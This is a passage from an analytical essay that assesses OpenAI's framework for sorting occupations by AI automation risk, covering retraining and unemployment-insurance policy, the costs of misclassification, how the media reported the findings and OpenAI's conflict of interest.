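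Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* gives costs for a scheme to insure against disruption from AI. To price any such scheme, a government has to estimate how many people will claim, but it needs to know their occupations only if premiums or benefits vary by occupation.

Tying help to a single cause of job loss has a poor record in the United States. Jacob Leibenluft's study, published by Equitable Growth (2026), draws lessons from the failures of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a long-running program for workers who lose their jobs because of foreign trade. The Economic Security Project sums up those lessons as matching the scale of the disruption, delivering help quickly and respecting workers' own choices. A similar program for AI would probably be even slower. If a company bought AI software, lost a big customer and dismissed 40 clerks in the same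 year, an official would have to decide how many of them lost their jobs because of AI.

Even the general safety net reaches few of the people it could help. According to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, almost 75% of potentially eligible unemployed people did not apply for benefits in 2022, partly because the rules were confusing and the application was complicated. If simpler forms persuaded half of eligible people to apply instead of a quarter, unemployment insurance would reach twice as many of them, which would help people who have already lost a job more than any improvement to OpenAI's classifications could.

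Other policies do depend on judgments about particular occupations. A legislature can't write a staffing standard without deciding which profession it covers, and a college can't offer a course without deciding what to train people for. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), published in June, covers a wider range of policies than Richmond does and sorts them into four kinds:

- "brakes", which slow automation down
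- "steers", which influence what employers and workers choose
- "buffers", which strengthen the safety net
- "shifts", such as a shorter working week or a different division of the wealth that AI produces

Richmond's advice is mostly steers, with some buffers. Staffing standards come closest to a brake, and none of the advice for the four groups resembles a shift. Brookings also points to policies emerging in US states, including requirements to keep a person involved in automated work and a "right to retraining".

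### A state agency with 2,000 training places

Suppose a state has 10,000 workers in occupations at high automation risk and 30,000 in other exposed occupations. Its employment agency can pay for 2,000 training places at $5,000 each. Over the next two years, 10% of the high-risk workers and 3% of the others will lose their jobs, though nobody knows which ones.

The agency could offer all 2,000 places to high-risk workers immediately, but only about 200 would go to people who later lose their jobs. If it instead kept the places for people who have lost a job, whatever their occupation, it would have enough for all 1,900 of them. The label is a bad way to hand out places in this example, even though it is correct, since high-risk workers are more than three times as likely to lose their jobs.

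Training people in advance makes sense when the risk is high enough. If a finished course is worth $20,000 to someone who loses their job and nothing to someone who keeps it, early training pays off when

probability of losing the job > cost of the course / value of the course = 5,000 / 20,000 = 25%.

The clerks in the example face a 10% risk, so the agency should wait. The agency couldn't use OpenAI's results to do this calculation for a real occupation, because the framework doesn't give a probability of job loss.

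The agency could use the framework to decide where to check benefit claims and vacancies more often, such as towns with many data-entry clerks and call-center workers. It could then arrange courses there when an employer announces layoffs. But if it waits until then, people would be retraining after their pay had stopped and would need income support. For this reason, the Niskanen Center's *We must diversify our workforce bets* proposes stronger unemployment insurance as well as better training. It also warns against putting all the retraining money into one big bet.

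That warning matters most when the agency chooses what to train people for. It can see who has lost a job, but it has to predict which occupations will still have openings in three years. Local vacancies and official projections are better guides to this than OpenAI's growth group, which depends more on the demand estimates than any other group does. Offering several small courses is also safer than offering one large one.

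Occupation labels also don't show who would struggle after a layoff. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, considered workers' savings, age, skills and local job opportunities. Of 37.1 million highly exposed workers, 26.5 million are in jobs where people are on average well placed to find new work. Another 6.1 million, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, are not well placed on average, and 86% of these workers are women. Because these are also averages, an agency would still have to ask each jobseeker about savings and skills.

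This seems to conflict with the finding by Korinek and colleagues that unemployed office and sales workers move into other kinds of work more often than managers and professionals do. But a quick move to a new job isn't always a good one, since a clerk with no savings may have to take the first warehouse job on offer, while a lawyer can afford to wait.

### The cost of a wrong label

| Label | What happens instead | Who bears the cost |
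|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | Employment holds up | Workers who retrained for nothing, and employers who can't find new staff because students avoided the field |
| Will reorganize | AI can do the whole job | Customers, who pay for people that a staffing rule no longer needs to require, and workers who stayed too long |
| Grow with AI | Employment falls | People who spent time and money on training for jobs that disappeared |
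| Less immediate change | Employment falls | Workers who got no warning, and towns that made no plans |

Radiology is one example of a false alarm. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* recalls that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton suggested a decade ago that nobody should train as a radiologist, because AI would replace them. Radiology jobs are now more popular than ever. If Congress had subsidized retraining for radiologists, the money would have gone to people who didn't need it. The article therefore recommends that governments improve their response to economic shocks of any kind.

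OpenAI's method might have avoided the worst of this mistake. Radiologists are licensed and accountable for their diagnoses, so Richmond's rules would probably have kept them out of the high-risk group. But the method could still have put them among the jobs that will reorganize and may shrink, unless it predicted enough extra demand for scans.

The harm from a misclassified occupation also depends on how a government uses the label. If a government monitors an occupation that turns out to be safe, it wastes a few hours of an analyst's time. If it pays thousands of people to leave that occupation, it wastes millions of dollars and damages some of their careers. A rough classification is good enough for deciding which occupations to monitor, but it is a poor basis for decisions that are hard to reverse, particularly for jobs near a cutoff.

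### One bookkeeper and one label

A bookkeeper might read in OpenAI's web article that "some" bookkeeping roles are at high automation risk. This does not mean that the bookkeeper's own job will disappear. Nor does it mean that the job has an 18% chance of disappearing, because the 18% is a share of all US jobs.

The three questions behind the label are more useful than the label itself. A bookkeeper who spends 30 hours a week entering invoices and 10 hours chasing late payments and advising the owner has more to worry about than a colleague with the opposite mix. A sensible response is to ask for more of the advisory work, which does little harm if the label turns out to be wrong. Quitting to take a two-year degree is expensive, so that decision should depend on other evidence, such as whether local companies are still hiring bookkeepers.

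An employer has much better information than OpenAI did. Richmond had to ask a language model how customers would respond to a lower price, while an accounting firm can cut its fees by 10% at one office and count the new clients. The firm also knows how long each task takes and which documents need a signature. If it instead stops hiring trainees because it read that bookkeeping is at high risk, it may run short of experienced staff in a few years. If many firms do the same, employment will fall and the high-risk label will look correct, even if AI couldn't have done the work.

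Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) advises companies to decide in advance how they will use the time AI saves, so that they don't cut jobs by default. It also recommends retraining workers as their roles change and redesigning early-career jobs. These are good suggestions for a firm with either kind of bookkeeper, and the firm can follow them without knowing how OpenAI's framework classifies the job.

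### How people received the work

In the National Review, Michael Strain called the US report "insightful" and its analysis more nuanced than a ranking by exposure. Strain also praised OpenAI's commitment to sharing what it learns from its users. Given Strain's work with OpenAI, this opinion is informed but not independent. Strain was cautious about specific long-run predictions but confident that AI would raise workers' productivity and incomes overall in the long run, a claim the framework doesn't test.

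MarketWatch's report shows how easily readers can misunderstand the four groups. Kollmeyer wrote that 18% of jobs are at relatively higher risk of being "eliminated" in the near term, which overstates the result by treating pressure on an occupation as the loss of every job in it. The mistake is understandable, because Richmond refers in passing to jobs that are "completely automatable", despite the OpenAI report's disclaimer. Kollmeyer then made the result sound better than it is by adding that reorganization or expansion is more likely among these jobs than outright losses. Richmond says this about highly exposed jobs in general, but the 18% excludes those expected to reorganize or grow.

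The strongest objections to using the framework come from the wider policy debate, including Goodger and Wierzbicka's criticism of AI companies that give policy advice. The Argument's case against aid for specific occupations would apply even if all of OpenAI's estimates were accurate.

### OpenAI's interest in the answer

OpenAI sells the technology whose effects it is estimating. It benefits if customers believe that AI can do a lot of work, and if governments believe that the harm to workers will be manageable. A report that finds high exposure but puts only 18% of jobs at high risk supports both beliefs. OpenAI also chose to lead with the 18% figure, although its method points toward less demand for labor in 42% of jobs.

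However, some of Richmond's choices make the results look worse for OpenAI. For example, the strict definition of human necessity raises the 18%, and the published unemployment figures don't clearly support the framework. There is no sign that anyone adjusted the numbers to reach a convenient total. The bigger danger is that OpenAI's staff, like most people, check results less carefully when they find them reasonable.

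Readers can check some of the work because the 2023 task labels, the government's unemployment survey, the group averages for ChatGPT use and the main European sorting rules are public. Bias would be hardest to detect in the demand and human necessity ratings for each occupation, which are unpublished. An outside group could take a random sample of perhaps 100 occupations and have each one rated by another company's model and by a panel of people who work in it. If the new ratings also put roughly 18% of employment at high risk, OpenAI's interest in the results would matter much less.

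The policy advice deserves separate scrutiny because universal AI literacy and national plans to promote adoption would bring OpenAI more customers, though they could also be good for workers. Anthropic, which offers its business customers training alongside its products, has a similar interest. Richmond's call for governments to invest in better occupational measurement doesn't serve OpenAI in the same way, because good public data on tasks, hiring and AI use would make it easier to prove OpenAI wrong and leave governments less dependent on its estimates.
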